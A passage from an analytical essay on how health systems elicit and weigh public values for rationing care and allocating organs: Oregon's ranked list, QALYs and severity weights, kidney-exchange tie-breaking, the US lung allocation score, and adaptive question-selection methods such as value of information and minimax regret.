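That may be too much to conclude from this list, because the survey data behind it were poor. According to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to the Office of Technology Assessment's report, 38% of respondents gave some logically inconsistent answers. Some of the weights were also absurd, with being overweight or having acne lowering quality of life by 0.215 and losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma lowering it by only 0.114. The interviewers had asked about losing consciousness only in combination with being bedridden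 and needing help to eat, so the 0.114 measured how much worse it made a life that was already very bad. A list based on such weights could have failed even if Oregonians were happy to add up everyone's gains.

For its 1991 list, the commission sorted 709 pairs of conditions and treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories after public hearings and meetings. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first. Net benefit now mattered mainly for the order within a category. The commissioners then reviewed the list line by line and moved any pairs that looked out of place. Nearly a quarter of the pairs ended up at least 100 lines from where the method had put them.

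The method in use since 2008 scores allocation preferences directly. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) sets out nine categories, with weights from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for care that makes little difference. The commission multiplies the weight by the sum of several impact scores, by the treatment's effectiveness, and by how often patients need it. For schizophrenia this gives 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600, and for a minor sprain 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2. The impact scores include effects on people other than the patient and how vulnerable the affected population is. Cost only breaks ties. The results fit the commissioners' judgment better than those of the previous method, since they had to move fewer than 5% of the lines by hand, compared with over 70% before, but they had also chosen the weights.

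### Asking people to ration

Researchers can test whether people accept allocations based on their own utilities by asking them to make the resulting choices. Ubel, Loewenstein and colleagues (1996) did this with economics students in *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*. A first survey measured each student's utilities for three health states with a rating scale, a standard gamble or a time trade-off. A second survey asked the same students which of two groups of patients to treat, with group sizes chosen so that each student's own utilities made the two options equally good. For example, a student who gave a state a utility of 0.9 should have been indifferent between curing ten people of it and saving one person from fatal appendicitis.

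The students gave more priority to saving lives and to treating the severely ill than their utilities implied, whichever method had produced those utilities. They valued treating severely ill people between ten and 100,000 times more than predicted. For the student in the example, saving one life would then be worth between 100 and a million cures.

Measurement error in the utilities could not plausibly explain the top of that range, so the students were probably considering something that the first survey hadn't covered. But their rationing choices were also inconsistent with each other. A treatment that counted as ten times more beneficial than another in one scenario counted as 100 times more beneficial in a different one. The study is therefore good evidence that people reject allocations derived from their own utilities, but it doesn't reliably show what they would choose instead.

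One proposal is to elicit allocation preferences from the start. A person trade-off asks how many lives saved would be as good as curing, say, 100 people of a condition. If the answer is 25, each cure is worth a quarter of a life, and the condition gets a value of

$$1 - \frac{\text{lives saved}}{\text{people cured}} = 1 - \frac{25}{100} = 0.75.$$

The same person might say that, for a patient, the condition is halfway between death and normal health, which gives a utility of 0.5. At 0.5, curing 100 people would be worth as much as saving 50 lives. Supporters of the person trade-off argue that its figure of 0.75 is the right one for setting priorities, because it came from a question about priorities.

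A patient deciding whether to risk an operation needs to know how bad their condition is to live with. A person trade-off value would be the wrong number to use, because it mixes this with a view about who deserves priority. Ubel and colleagues also thought the method could not replace the established ones until researchers could get consistent answers from it.

### Whether the rankings or the reactions are wrong

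People who object to a ranking that follows from their own answers may be mistaken. Ubel, who had led the 1996 study, and Baron suspected a bias called the prominence effect, in which people choosing between options focus on the attribute that seems most important and neglect the rest. In an earlier experiment, people chose between a highway program that saved 100 lives for $55 million and one that saved 30 lives for $12 million. Most chose the larger program. When similar people were asked how many lives the $55 million program would have to save to be as attractive as the smaller one, they usually gave a number above 100, which implies that the smaller program was better.

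A priority list could lead people to overlook how many patients each treatment can help. Suppose one treatment costs $100 and gives each patient 0.01 QALYs, and another costs $10,000 and gives each patient 1 QALY. Either way, $10,000 buys 1 QALY. Someone comparing the trivial benefit with the large one wants to move the large one up the list, without considering that the same money could give 100 people the cheaper treatment.

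To test this, Baron and Ubel asked 70 people online to rate the value of 16 treatments, from bandaging a sprained ankle to a liver transplant, taking cost into account. Participants then saw the treatments ranked by their own ratings, with costs still shown, and could ask to move any of them. Among the 47 who did, expensive treatments tended to move up, though the average correlation between cost and upward moves was only 0.11.

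The tendency was much stronger in a later experiment, where participants gave person trade-offs without seeing costs and the researchers made the list by dividing the resulting benefits by cost. The correlation was 0.43, about the same as for a list based on simple ratings. It was 0.47 when the researchers repeated the experiment with new participants and began each line of the list with the number of people treated. These results are a problem for the person trade-off as well, because if it had captured people's allocation preferences, they should have had no systematic reason to change a list made from their own answers.

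People gave different answers in different tasks, but these experiments don't establish which answer is mistaken. Some of the most expensive treatments were for deadly conditions, so people who moved them up the list could have been acting on a considered view that the gravely ill come first. The first experiment is some evidence against this, because participants could already have allowed for severity in their ratings, but its effect was small. Baron and Ubel accept that fairness may also matter, as may the rule of rescue, the urge to save people in immediate danger whatever the cost. They also note that their lists were hypothetical and that their volunteers may not resemble the people who complain about real lists.

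Oregon's commissioners, who had a real list to correct, did consider cost. The 1991 ranking they reviewed had left it out, and they moved 15 of the 25 treatments costing $100,000 or more down by at least 100 lines. Perhaps people reviewing a list look for whatever its formula has left out. Baron and Ubel advise against such corrections and prefer to repeat the elicitation more carefully. That is sensible if the original answers were at fault, but it won't correct a formula that leaves out severity.

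### Weighting QALYs by severity

NICE keeps the QALY as its measure of benefit but gives QALYs more weight when patients are severely ill. The weight depends on how much health patients lose to the condition under current care. Absolute shortfall measures this loss as the number of QALYs they can expect to lose compared with similar people without the condition. NICE applies no extra weight to a shortfall below 12 QALYs, multiplies the QALYs gained by 1.2 if the shortfall is between 12 and 18, and by 1.7 if it is 18 or more.

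Suppose a 40-year-old would normally expect 35 more QALYs but can expect only 15 because of a disease. The shortfall is 20, so a drug that adds 1 QALY counts as adding 1.7. At NICE's standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, the drug could cost between £42,500 and £59,500 for each QALY it actually produces.

An older patient whose condition reduces their expected QALYs from 10 to 0.4 loses almost all of them, but the loss is still less than 12 QALYs. NICE therefore also considers proportional shortfall, the share of expected QALYs lost to the condition, which is 96% for this patient. In practice, this share determines the weight in most decisions.

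The severity weight separates two judgments that a person trade-off combines. Health-state utilities still measure how much patients gain, and the multiplier represents how much priority those gains should have. Anyone who disagrees with the multiplier of 1.7 can change it without interviewing the public again about back pain. The separation isn't complete, because analysts calculate the shortfall from the same utilities. When analysts rechecked 57 past decisions with the new value set, the severity weight fell in two of them.

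The weights are also small compared with the preferences that Ubel and colleagues found. If saving a life qualifies for the higher weight of 1.7, it counts as much as 17 cures worth 0.1 each, instead of ten. The students' choices implied that it should count as much as at least 100 such cures. Those choices were too inconsistent to provide a better number, but they suggest that 1.7 is too low for some people who think saving lives should come first.

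### Patients' values or the public's

Utilities depend on who is asked, because people who live with a condition often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it do. Oregon's survey found this difference, and in August 1992 the federal government refused to approve the state's list because of it. In a letter that Terdal reprinted, the US Department of Health and Human Services argued that the survey had quantified stereotypes about disabled people, contrary to the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the list. But the state's analysis showed that replacing every survey value with 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

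Part of the gap probably comes from adaptation. Someone who becomes paralyzed may learn new skills, change jobs, find other pleasures and stop comparing each day with life before the injury. A healthy person who imagines paralysis is likely to think of the loss and overlook this later adjustment. On this view, patients know more about living with the condition, so their values should count.

But adaptation can also mean learning to expect less. A person who has been in pain so long that they no longer remember life without it may rate their health highly and still have a great deal to gain from a cure. Harsanyi's principle, that what is good for people is what they themselves want, gives no clear answer because the same person wants different things before and after adapting. *Individual preferences and social justice* rejects the principle and argues for a standard of welfare that doesn't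 depend on preferences.

NICE wants to give taxpayers and potential patients a say. That is a good reason to ask the public how to divide the budget, but a weaker reason to ask them, as the valuation interviews do, how bad it would be to have an illness they have never had.

Switching to patients' values would not always help disabled people. Oregon's respondents rated life in bed, or in a wheelchair that someone else controls, at 0.44. Suppose people who live this way rate it at 0.80.

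| Benefit lasting one year | Public's value, 0.44 | Patients' value, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a patient to full health | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Keeping a patient alive in the same state | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Higher values for poor health states favor keeping people alive over treating their disabilities, as with NICE's new value set. Using 0.80 to value survival and 0.44 to value cures would avoid that result, but a cure would then add 0.56, so saving and curing the same person would produce 0.80 + 0.56 = 1.36 QALYs in a year, more than a healthy person can have. Someone may well believe both that disabled people's lives are worth as much as anyone's and that treating disability is very important, but no single utility for the state can express both beliefs.

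Oregon settled the matter by removing the survey data. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the federal government would accept only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, so the commissioners' own judgment carried more weight. The dispute over QALYs returned three decades later. Senate Bill 1508, which the governor signed in March 2024, prohibits the state's Health Evidence Review Commission from relying on QALYs or similar measures starting January 1, 2025. In *Changes to HERC statute* (2024), Gingerich, the commission's director, told its members that staff would black out QALYs in the research articles they read. Gingerich agreed that the measure can discriminate against people who will never return to perfect health, but reported that in most recent cases QALYs had supported covering more treatments.

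Separately, federal officials have required Oregon to stop using the ranked list for its main purpose, deciding what Medicaid covers, by January 1, 2027. From then on, Oregon will decide whether a treatment is medically necessary for the patient and will no longer refuse it because of its rank. The draft plan for the change in *Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the list had 641 lines in 2026, of which the state funded 470. The state expects the additional services to raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7%.

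## Weighing one recipient against another

Researchers can also describe two patients and ask which should get a kidney, without eliciting health-state utilities. The answer already includes whatever priority the respondent gives to the young, the very ill or people with children. But someone must first decide which facts about the patients the respondent sees.

### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

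Freedman and colleagues used this approach for kidney exchange. Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. Two such pairs can swap, with each donor giving to the other pair's patient. Three or four pairs can also trade in a loop. Surgeons do all the operations in a loop at once so no donor can back out after their patient has received a kidney. Software searches the pool for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants.

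Often several sets of swaps are equally large. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. Two people get kidneys whichever swap the software picks, and its choice may depend only on details of the code. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use the public's judgments to break such ties.

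The researchers first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. They set aside attributes that the US system already used and counted the rest. Age had 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, health affected by behavior had 53 and 5, and other aspects of health had 44 and 9. Dependents came next with 18 and 5, and criminal record had 9 and 4. Because support fell sharply after the third category, they kept only the first three. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count.

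Each attribute then took one of two values. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged all 28, and the Bradley-Terry model turned their 8,092 choices into scores.

| Patient | Comparisons won | Score |
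|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, light drinker, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, light drinker, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, heavy drinker, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

These scores let each profile have its own value. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a linear utility function. Their paper appears to print several of the resulting scores beside the wrong profiles, but swapping neighboring rows makes the scores fit the answers. With that correction, being 70 rather than 30 lowers a patient's utility by about 2.4, heavy drinking by 2.0 and cancer by 1.2. Drinking and cancer together lower utility more than the 40-year age difference does, so the healthy 70-year-old who rarely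 drinks ranks above the 30-year-old with both problems. Three weights reproduce the order of all eight profiles, so adding up the effects of these attributes loses little information.

The matching software uses the scores in two steps. It first finds the largest number of patients, *Q*, who can receive kidneys, ignoring everything about them except medical compatibility. Then, among the sets of swaps that treat *Q* patients, it picks the one with the highest total score:

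$$\max_M \sum_{i \in M} w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad |M| = Q,$$

where *M* is the set of patients who receive kidneys and $w_i$ is the score of patient *i*'s profile.

Freedman and colleagues ran the ordinary software and the version with the tie-breaker 20 times each on an exchange simulated over five years. Each proposed match had a 50% chance of falling through, since many do in practice. Both versions matched about 61.7% of pairs. The ordinary software matched patients at nearly the same rate for every profile, but with the tie-breaker, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as patients with the bottom one.

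A tie-breaker can have a large effect because it applies every time the software runs, and patients who lose a tie stay in the pool to face the next one. The effect fell almost entirely on patients who were already hard to match. Patients with blood type O can take a kidney only from a type O donor, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients, so pairs with such a patient or donor have few chances to swap. Among these pairs, patients with high scores became much more likely to be matched, and patients with low scores much less likely.

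The sizes of the scores mattered very little. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers between 0.993 and 1, in the same order, the simulation gave almost the same results. This makes sense if most ties are a choice between two patients, because the patient with the higher score then wins, however small the gap. Errors in the fitted scores would do little harm unless they changed the order. But the order depends on which facts people saw, and Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using theirs. They write that a real exchange would need finer age categories than 30 and 70, and that the people judging should be able to ask an expert what skin cancer in remission means for a patient's prospects.

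### Asking directly for the weights

The US ranks candidates for donor lungs by a composite score, and the score's designers asked about weights more directly. OPTN (2021) presented the score as the first use of continuous distribution, which does away with the old system's rigid boundaries. Under the old system, a candidate just inside a circle around the donor hospital could rank ahead of a sicker candidate just outside it.

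To help set the weights, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, a method that Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare the attributes themselves, two at a time, and say which is more important and by how much, from 1 for equally important to 9 for extremely more important. Suppose someone judges medical urgency twice as important as survival after transplant, and judges each of these four times as important as placement efficiency, which is mostly about how far the lungs must travel. The answers go into a matrix, with the reverse of each comparison as a fraction:

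| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 55% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 34% |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 | 11% |

The geometric mean of the first row is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2. Dividing each row's mean by the sum of the three means, 3.66, gives the weights. Saaty's own procedure takes the weights from the matrix's principal eigenvector, the list of positive numbers *w* for which $Aw = \lambda_{\max} w$. With three attributes, the two procedures give the same weights.

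This person's answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is twice as important as survival, and survival is four times as important as efficiency, then urgency should be eight times as important as efficiency, but the person said four. The weights are a compromise that makes urgency about five times as important as efficiency. Saaty's consistency ratio measures this inconsistency. For perfectly consistent answers, $\lambda_{\max}$ equals the number of attributes, which is 3, but here it is 3.054. The ratio is (3.054 − 3)/2, or 0.027, divided by 0.58, the average of the same quantity for matrices of this size filled in at random. This gives 0.05, which is below the usual limit of 0.1.

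OPTN invited the transplant community to do this in the summer of 2020, and *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the results. The 196 participants included transplant hospital professionals (44%) and patients (31%), and they spent an average of about eight minutes each. The next table shows their weights, with six groups of participants counted equally, beside the weights in the score itself.

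| Attribute | Community, 2020 | Original score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Being under 18 | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Biology that makes matching hard | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Having donated an organ | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The averages hide large differences between groups. People who work for organ procurement organizations, which recover organs from donors, ranked prior donation first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Only transplant hospital professionals ranked urgency first. When members of the public were asked to divide weight between urgency and survival after transplant, they gave urgency 36%, compared with 67% under the policy at the time.

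These weights were advisory. According to the summary of an October 2020 committee meeting (OPTN, 2020), the results could help inform the score, and the lung committee was preparing to take the exercise again itself. Alcorn reminded the committee that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

The question is also ambiguous. An attribute's weight is the number of points a candidate gains by going from 0 to 1 on its rating scale, so whether urgency deserves twice the weight of distance depends on how much distance the scale covers. When a research firm approximated the old policy with a points formula, it found that proximity had 81% of the weight. The firm had compared a candidate at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and the share was far smaller at less extreme distances. If someone calls urgency twice as important as efficiency without a particular range in mind,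 their answer doesn't determine how many miles a given risk of death is worth.

An attribute's description can change too. Participants in 2020 compared urgency with the chance of surviving at least one year after a transplant, and some commented that one year was too short. The adopted score uses five-year survival. Someone who gave one-year survival a low rating might have rated five-year survival much higher.

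Comparisons between two described patients don't have this problem, because the levels are part of the question. But they require many more questions, or fewer attributes. Zilberstein and colleagues object that asking people about the rule for choosing recipients confuses means with ends, and this objection applies to both methods.

### The lung score in 2026

OPTN began using the lung score in 2023. Early national and multicenter analyses found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026). But the score's introduction also coincided with a rise in allocation out of sequence, in which an organ goes to someone other than the next candidate on the list.

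In November 2025, OPTN's board responded with an emergency change that raised the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights proportionally. The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, announced in May 2026 that the new weights were in effect (HRSA, 2026).

Raising the efficiency weight by five points can reverse a decision. Suppose two candidates differ only in urgency and distance. The sicker one scores 0.3 higher on the urgency scale, and the nearer one scores 0.6 higher on the efficiency scale. Under the original weights, the sicker candidate gains 7.5 points from urgency and the nearer one gains 6 from efficiency, so the sicker candidate gets the offer. Under the revised weights, the sicker candidate gains 7.1 points and the nearer one gains 9, so the nearer candidate gets it.

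The community had ranked placement efficiency last. The board raised its weight because of concerns about whether hospitals and procurement organizations would follow the list, which participants had not been asked about. A weight that fairly reflects people's values may still need adjusting if the people who handle organs ignore the resulting order. But after that adjustment, the 15% no longer shows how much anyone values a short journey.

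People disagree about whether the adjustment's benefits outweigh its harms. OPTN's lung committee unanimously opposed it, fearing that more of the most urgent candidates would die waiting, according to *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* from the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group that campaigns against the change. ISHLT (2026), the international society of heart and lung transplant professionals, found too little evidence for either the new weights or the emergency procedure. Public comment closed on July 3, 2026, after which the board was to vote on making the change permanent.

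Work on scores for other organs has stalled, including the kidney score that OPTN was still drafting in early 2025. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a pause in all new policy work on continuous distribution so that OPTN could deal with out-of-sequence allocation first, and HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) says the pause will last until that work is complete. In October 2026, Zilberstein and colleagues described the approach as under consideration for hearts.

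### Which facts about a patient may count

The lung committee chose its attributes in 2019, with federal transplant law in mind, before the wider community compared them. They do not include dependents, criminal record, drinking or work. Academic surveys have been less restrictive. *Moral Change or Noise?* told respondents about child dependents and past violent crimes, and Boerstler and colleagues included expected working hours. A survey can measure how much weight people give such facts, but a large weight doesn't show that a public system should use them.

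Freedman and colleagues give one reason to leave some attributes out of the recipient profiles. People have biases that they reject on reflection and would not want a machine to copy. Most of their participants did not consider race an acceptable basis for priority, but the fitted scores might have included a racial preference if the profiles had mentioned race.

The other attributes need separate arguments. A court has already set the penalty for a crime, and denying the offender a kidney adds a second, which may be death. Giving priority by expected working hours favors people who are healthy, employed and free of caring duties. Kidney failure can itself stop people from working, so this may also penalize patients for their illness. Heavy drinking can contribute to kidney disease, so respondents may have given drinkers lower priority because they held them responsible for their condition.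 But no one allocating kidneys is well placed to judge how much choice someone had about drinking.

Whether to give priority to patients with dependents is a harder question. Losing a parent harms a child, and wanting to prevent that harm isn't prejudice. Oregon's ranking of treatments already counts effects on people other than the patient. But a patient without children has just as much to lose by dying, and a policy that considers dependents lowers that patient's chance of living because they are less useful to others.

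The usual reply is that leaving an attribute out is also a value judgment. In a linear utility function, it sets the attribute's weight to zero, and nothing in the mathematics makes that weight neutral. Ignoring dependents, for example, means holding that two otherwise identical patients have equal claims even if one is raising three children alone. Many people disagree with that judgment.

Exclusions can also be hard to reconcile with each other. Lung candidates gain points for having donated an organ but not for other contributions to people's lives. In the 2020 exercise, one participant argued that past donors deserve priority because they have helped other people get transplants, while another argued that donating should not "buy" anyone points.

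Asking the public which attributes to admit still leaves researchers with a judgment to make. Freedman and colleagues required more mentions in favor of an attribute than against it. Both dependents and criminal record passed, but the researchers excluded them by deciding to stop after the third category. They also acknowledge that people listed only what occurred to them, so many more might have accepted criminal record if asked about it directly. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* and found that participants disagreed about which facts were morally relevant.

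The reply is right that someone must choose, but it doesn't follow that survey respondents should. A legislature or a transplant board can give reasons for an exclusion, hear from the patients affected and change its decision. It isn't obvious that doctors should choose either. Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it matters that a patient has small children, and Keswani and colleagues cite research in which kidney specialists preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers.

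An attribute excluded from a score can still affect the result through the attributes that are included. The lung score has no separate category for age among adults. But staff told the lung committee that the model of survival after transplant used age for candidates over 45, so giving survival more weight would move older candidates down the list (OPTN, 2020). In a public comment on the 2026 revision, Elgharably and Chandrashekaran, who direct the lung transplant program at Tampa General Hospital, criticized the current score for the same effect.

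Survey respondents may use an attribute to infer something they were not told. Freedman and colleagues' profiles gave no life expectancy. Some people who chose the 30-year-old may have cared about youth itself, and others about how many years the kidney would provide. Those who chose the light drinker may have been thinking about blame or about prognosis. A survey could separate these reasons by stating that both patients would gain 15 years. If most people still preferred the light drinker, prognosis couldn't be the reason. Policymakers who want to consider prognosis but not blame could then use expected survival directly and leave drinking out.

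Analysts can also show how much excluding a feature changes the ranking of patients. If they remove drinking from Freedman and colleagues' linear function and keep the other two weights the same, 21 of the 28 pairs keep their order, four become ties and three reverse. One reversal involves a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank and a 30-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. The fitted scores imply that about two thirds of respondents would give the kidney to the older patient, but without drinking in the function, the kidney would go to the younger one.

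## Choosing the questions, by algorithm and by language model

Freedman and colleagues had only 28 pairs of patients, so they could show every pair to each respondent. Eight attributes with three values each would make about 21.5 million pairs, and someone judging one every ten seconds without a break would need almost seven years to finish.

People tire quickly of answering comparisons. Surveys of this kind usually stop at about ten, according to Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, so the choice of comparisons matters a great deal. If one patient would gain more years of life and has also waited longer than the other, nearly everyone will choose that patient, and the researcher learns nothing about how people trade years against waiting.

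### Halving what is unknown

Suppose a person cares about only two things, life years gained and time waited, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Life years have weight *w* and waiting has weight 1 − *w*, so the only unknown is *w*, which lies between 0 and 1.

If patient A is ahead by *a* on life years and patient B is ahead by *b* on waiting, the person prefers A when $wa > (1-w)b$, or in other words when

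$$w > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

Every comparison therefore tests whether *w* is above some cut point, which the researcher can move by changing the patients. The cut point is 0.5 when the patients' leads are equal and 0.75 when B's lead is three times A's.

The most efficient plan is to cut the remaining interval in half each time. For a person whose weight is 0.3 and who makes no mistakes, five questions go like this:

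| Question | Cut point | Choice | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | B | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | A | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | B | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | B | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | A | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

The last interval is 1/32 wide, or about 0.03. Five cut points picked at random would leave an interval about nine times as wide on average, if *w* is equally likely to lie anywhere.

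Suppose the person mistakenly chooses A on the first question. The interval becomes 0.5 to 1, and every later cut point lies above 0.5, so the person correctly chooses B four times in a row. The procedure ends with an interval from 0.5 to 0.53, which is as narrow as before but doesn't contain 0.3, and no further question could bring 0.3 back. The only sign of the mistake is the run of four identical choices, which someone with a weight of 0.51 would also make.

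Halving also leads toward the questions that people find hardest. By question 4, the cut point is within 0.02 of the person's own weight, so the two patients seem almost equally deserving and the choice is nearly random. A mistake at that stage does little harm because the interval is already close to the person's weight, while an early mistake is less likely but does much more harm.

### Information that changes the decision

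A researcher can give each weight a probability and revise it after every answer, instead of striking weights out. Suppose the person answers wrongly 10% of the time. After the slip on the first question, the weights below 0.5 still have a combined probability of 10%. If the researcher repeats the question and the person chooses B, that probability returns to 50%, and another B raises it to 90%.

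The usual measure of how much remains unknown is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the *i*th possible weight. It is zero when one weight is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question *q* is the average fall in entropy over its possible answers *y*:

$$IG(q) = H(w) - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, H(w \mid y, q).$$

An error-free comparison yields the most information, one bit, when its two answers are equally likely, which is why halving works so well. If 10% of answers are wrong, a comparison yields at most 0.53 bits, so it takes nine or ten questions to learn as much as from five error-free answers.

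However, the interview is usually meant to inform a decision, which may not require an exact weight. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) points out that information can be ignored if the burden of obtaining it outweighs the improvement to the decision.

Suppose an agency must choose between two policies. A years-first policy scores 1 on life years and 0 on waiting, so its utility is *w*. A balanced policy scores 0.6 on both, so its utility is 0.6 whatever *w* is. If every *w* is equally likely, the years-first policy has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agency should choose the balanced one. The next table shows what three possible questions would add.

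| Question | Information gain | Expected utility after the answer | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *w* above 0.2? | 0.72 bits | 0.600 | 0 |
| Is *w* above 0.5? | 1.00 bits | 0.675 | 0.075 |
| Is *w* above 0.6? | 0.97 bits | 0.680 | 0.080 |

The question about 0.2 yields plenty of information but doesn't help choose a policy. If the answer is yes, the average of the weights still possible is 0.6, and the years-first policy only ties with the balanced policy. If the answer is no, the balanced policy is better. The question about 0.5 yields the most information, but the question about 0.6 is more useful because it settles which policy is best.

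The last column is the value of information,

$$VOI(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\, \max_x EU(x \mid y) \;-\; \max_x EU(x),$$

where *EU(x)* is the expected utility of option *x*, averaged over the weights that are still possible. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, used this quantity to choose questions. They also proved that the best cut point for any one question is always a point where two strategies tie, as the two policies do at 0.6, so a computer has only a limited number of cut points to check.

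Chajewska and colleagues applied their method to prenatal testing. The available tests could detect Down's syndrome but raised the risk of miscarriage, and clinicians commonly recommended testing for every woman over 35. They found that the best choice depended heavily on how the woman felt about each outcome. Their model had 108 outcomes, far too many for a full set of standard gambles.

An earlier study had collected utilities from 51 pregnant women, and the program used them to set its starting probabilities, known as a prior, for the next patient. It then asked standard-gamble questions, switching between outcomes instead of pursuing each one until the patient was indifferent between it and the gamble. It stopped once the expected loss from giving its current advice fell below a threshold.

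The researchers estimated the prior from four fifths of the women and tested the program on the utilities of the rest. With a looser threshold, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and following its advice lost the women an average of 0.01 to 0.04 in utility on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold required 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the average loss to 0.015 or less. The first questions were also easy to answer because their cut points were an average of 0.41 away from the woman's own utility.

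These results are impressive, but they come from stored utilities, so they don't reflect the effects of fatigue or changes of mind. The women were also considering their own pregnancies, whereas a prior for allocation preferences would need a comparable database of views about other people. Some of the advice was bad despite the good averages, with a worst loss of 0.28 under the looser threshold.

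### Limiting the worst case

Advice that is nearly optimal on average is little comfort to the person who loses 0.28. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, make this objection to methods that rely on priors, and add that reasonable priors over utility functions are hard to construct. Their alternative needs no probabilities. It keeps a set *U* of all the utility functions that fit the answers so far, and calculates the maximum regret of each option:

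$$MR(x, U) = \max_{u \in U}\, \max_{x'}\, \left[u(x') - u(x)\right].$$

The maximum regret of an option *x* is the most utility the person could lose by accepting *x* instead of the best available option *x′*. The program recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, a rule known as minimax regret.

Before the person answers any questions, the years-first policy has a maximum regret of 0.6, which occurs if *w* is 0. The balanced policy has a maximum regret of 0.4, which occurs if *w* is 1, so the program recommends the balanced policy. Suppose the person then answers that *w* is above 0.5. The maximum regret of the years-first policy falls to 0.1, while that of the balanced policy stays at 0.4, so the program now recommends the years-first policy.

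Under this rule, adding a policy that the program would not recommend can reverse the order of the other two, which would matter in a public dispute. Suppose someone proposes a third policy, with a utility of 2(1 − *w*). If *w* is 0.5, this policy is worth 1, and the years-first policy falls short of it by 0.5. The maximum regret of the balanced policy stays at 0.4, so the program goes back to recommending the balanced policy. It does not recommend the new policy, which has a maximum regret of 1.

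Boutilier and colleagues tried several ways to choose questions. The simplest asks about the parameter with the widest remaining interval and halves that interval. With eight unknown parameters, each in an interval 1 unit wide, 32 such questions guarantee a maximum regret of no more than 0.5. Another strategy did much better in their experiments. It considers only parameters that affect the current recommendation or the rival option that produces its maximum regret.

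The calculations are manageable even when there are many options. In a rental-car example with about 62 billion combinations of features, a computer of the time found the minimax option in 15 seconds. But the method can't detect mistaken answers, because Boutilier and colleagues never ask a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. The halving procedure has the same limitation.

### Leaving room for mistakes

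Vayanos and colleagues kept the guarantee but allowed for some wrong answers. They developed their method for officials choosing between whole policies, in particular for housing homeless people in Los Angeles. It describes each policy by a list of results *x* and assumes that the official's utility is linear. A choice of policy A over policy B in question *k* would normally rule out all weights under which B is better. Here it imposes a looser condition:

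$$w^\top(x_A - x_B) \ge -\epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \epsilon_k \le \Gamma.$$

The number $\epsilon_k$ is the size of the mistake in answer *k*, and Γ is a limit on the total size of all the mistakes. If people's valuations vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the method sets the limit for *K* questions at $\Gamma = 2\sigma\sqrt{K}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(2p-1)$, where *p* is the probability that the total stays within the limit and $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse error function, which is used in calculations with the normal distribution.

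The person with a weight of 0.3 who answered the first question wrongly chose a patient worth 0.3 over one worth 0.7, a mistake of 0.4. With σ = 0.1 and *p* = 90%, the budget for five questions is 0.41, so the method narrowly keeps the true weight. If the true weight had been 0.1, the same answer would have been a mistake of 0.8, and the method would have excluded that weight. This is reasonable because people seldom confuse options so far apart.

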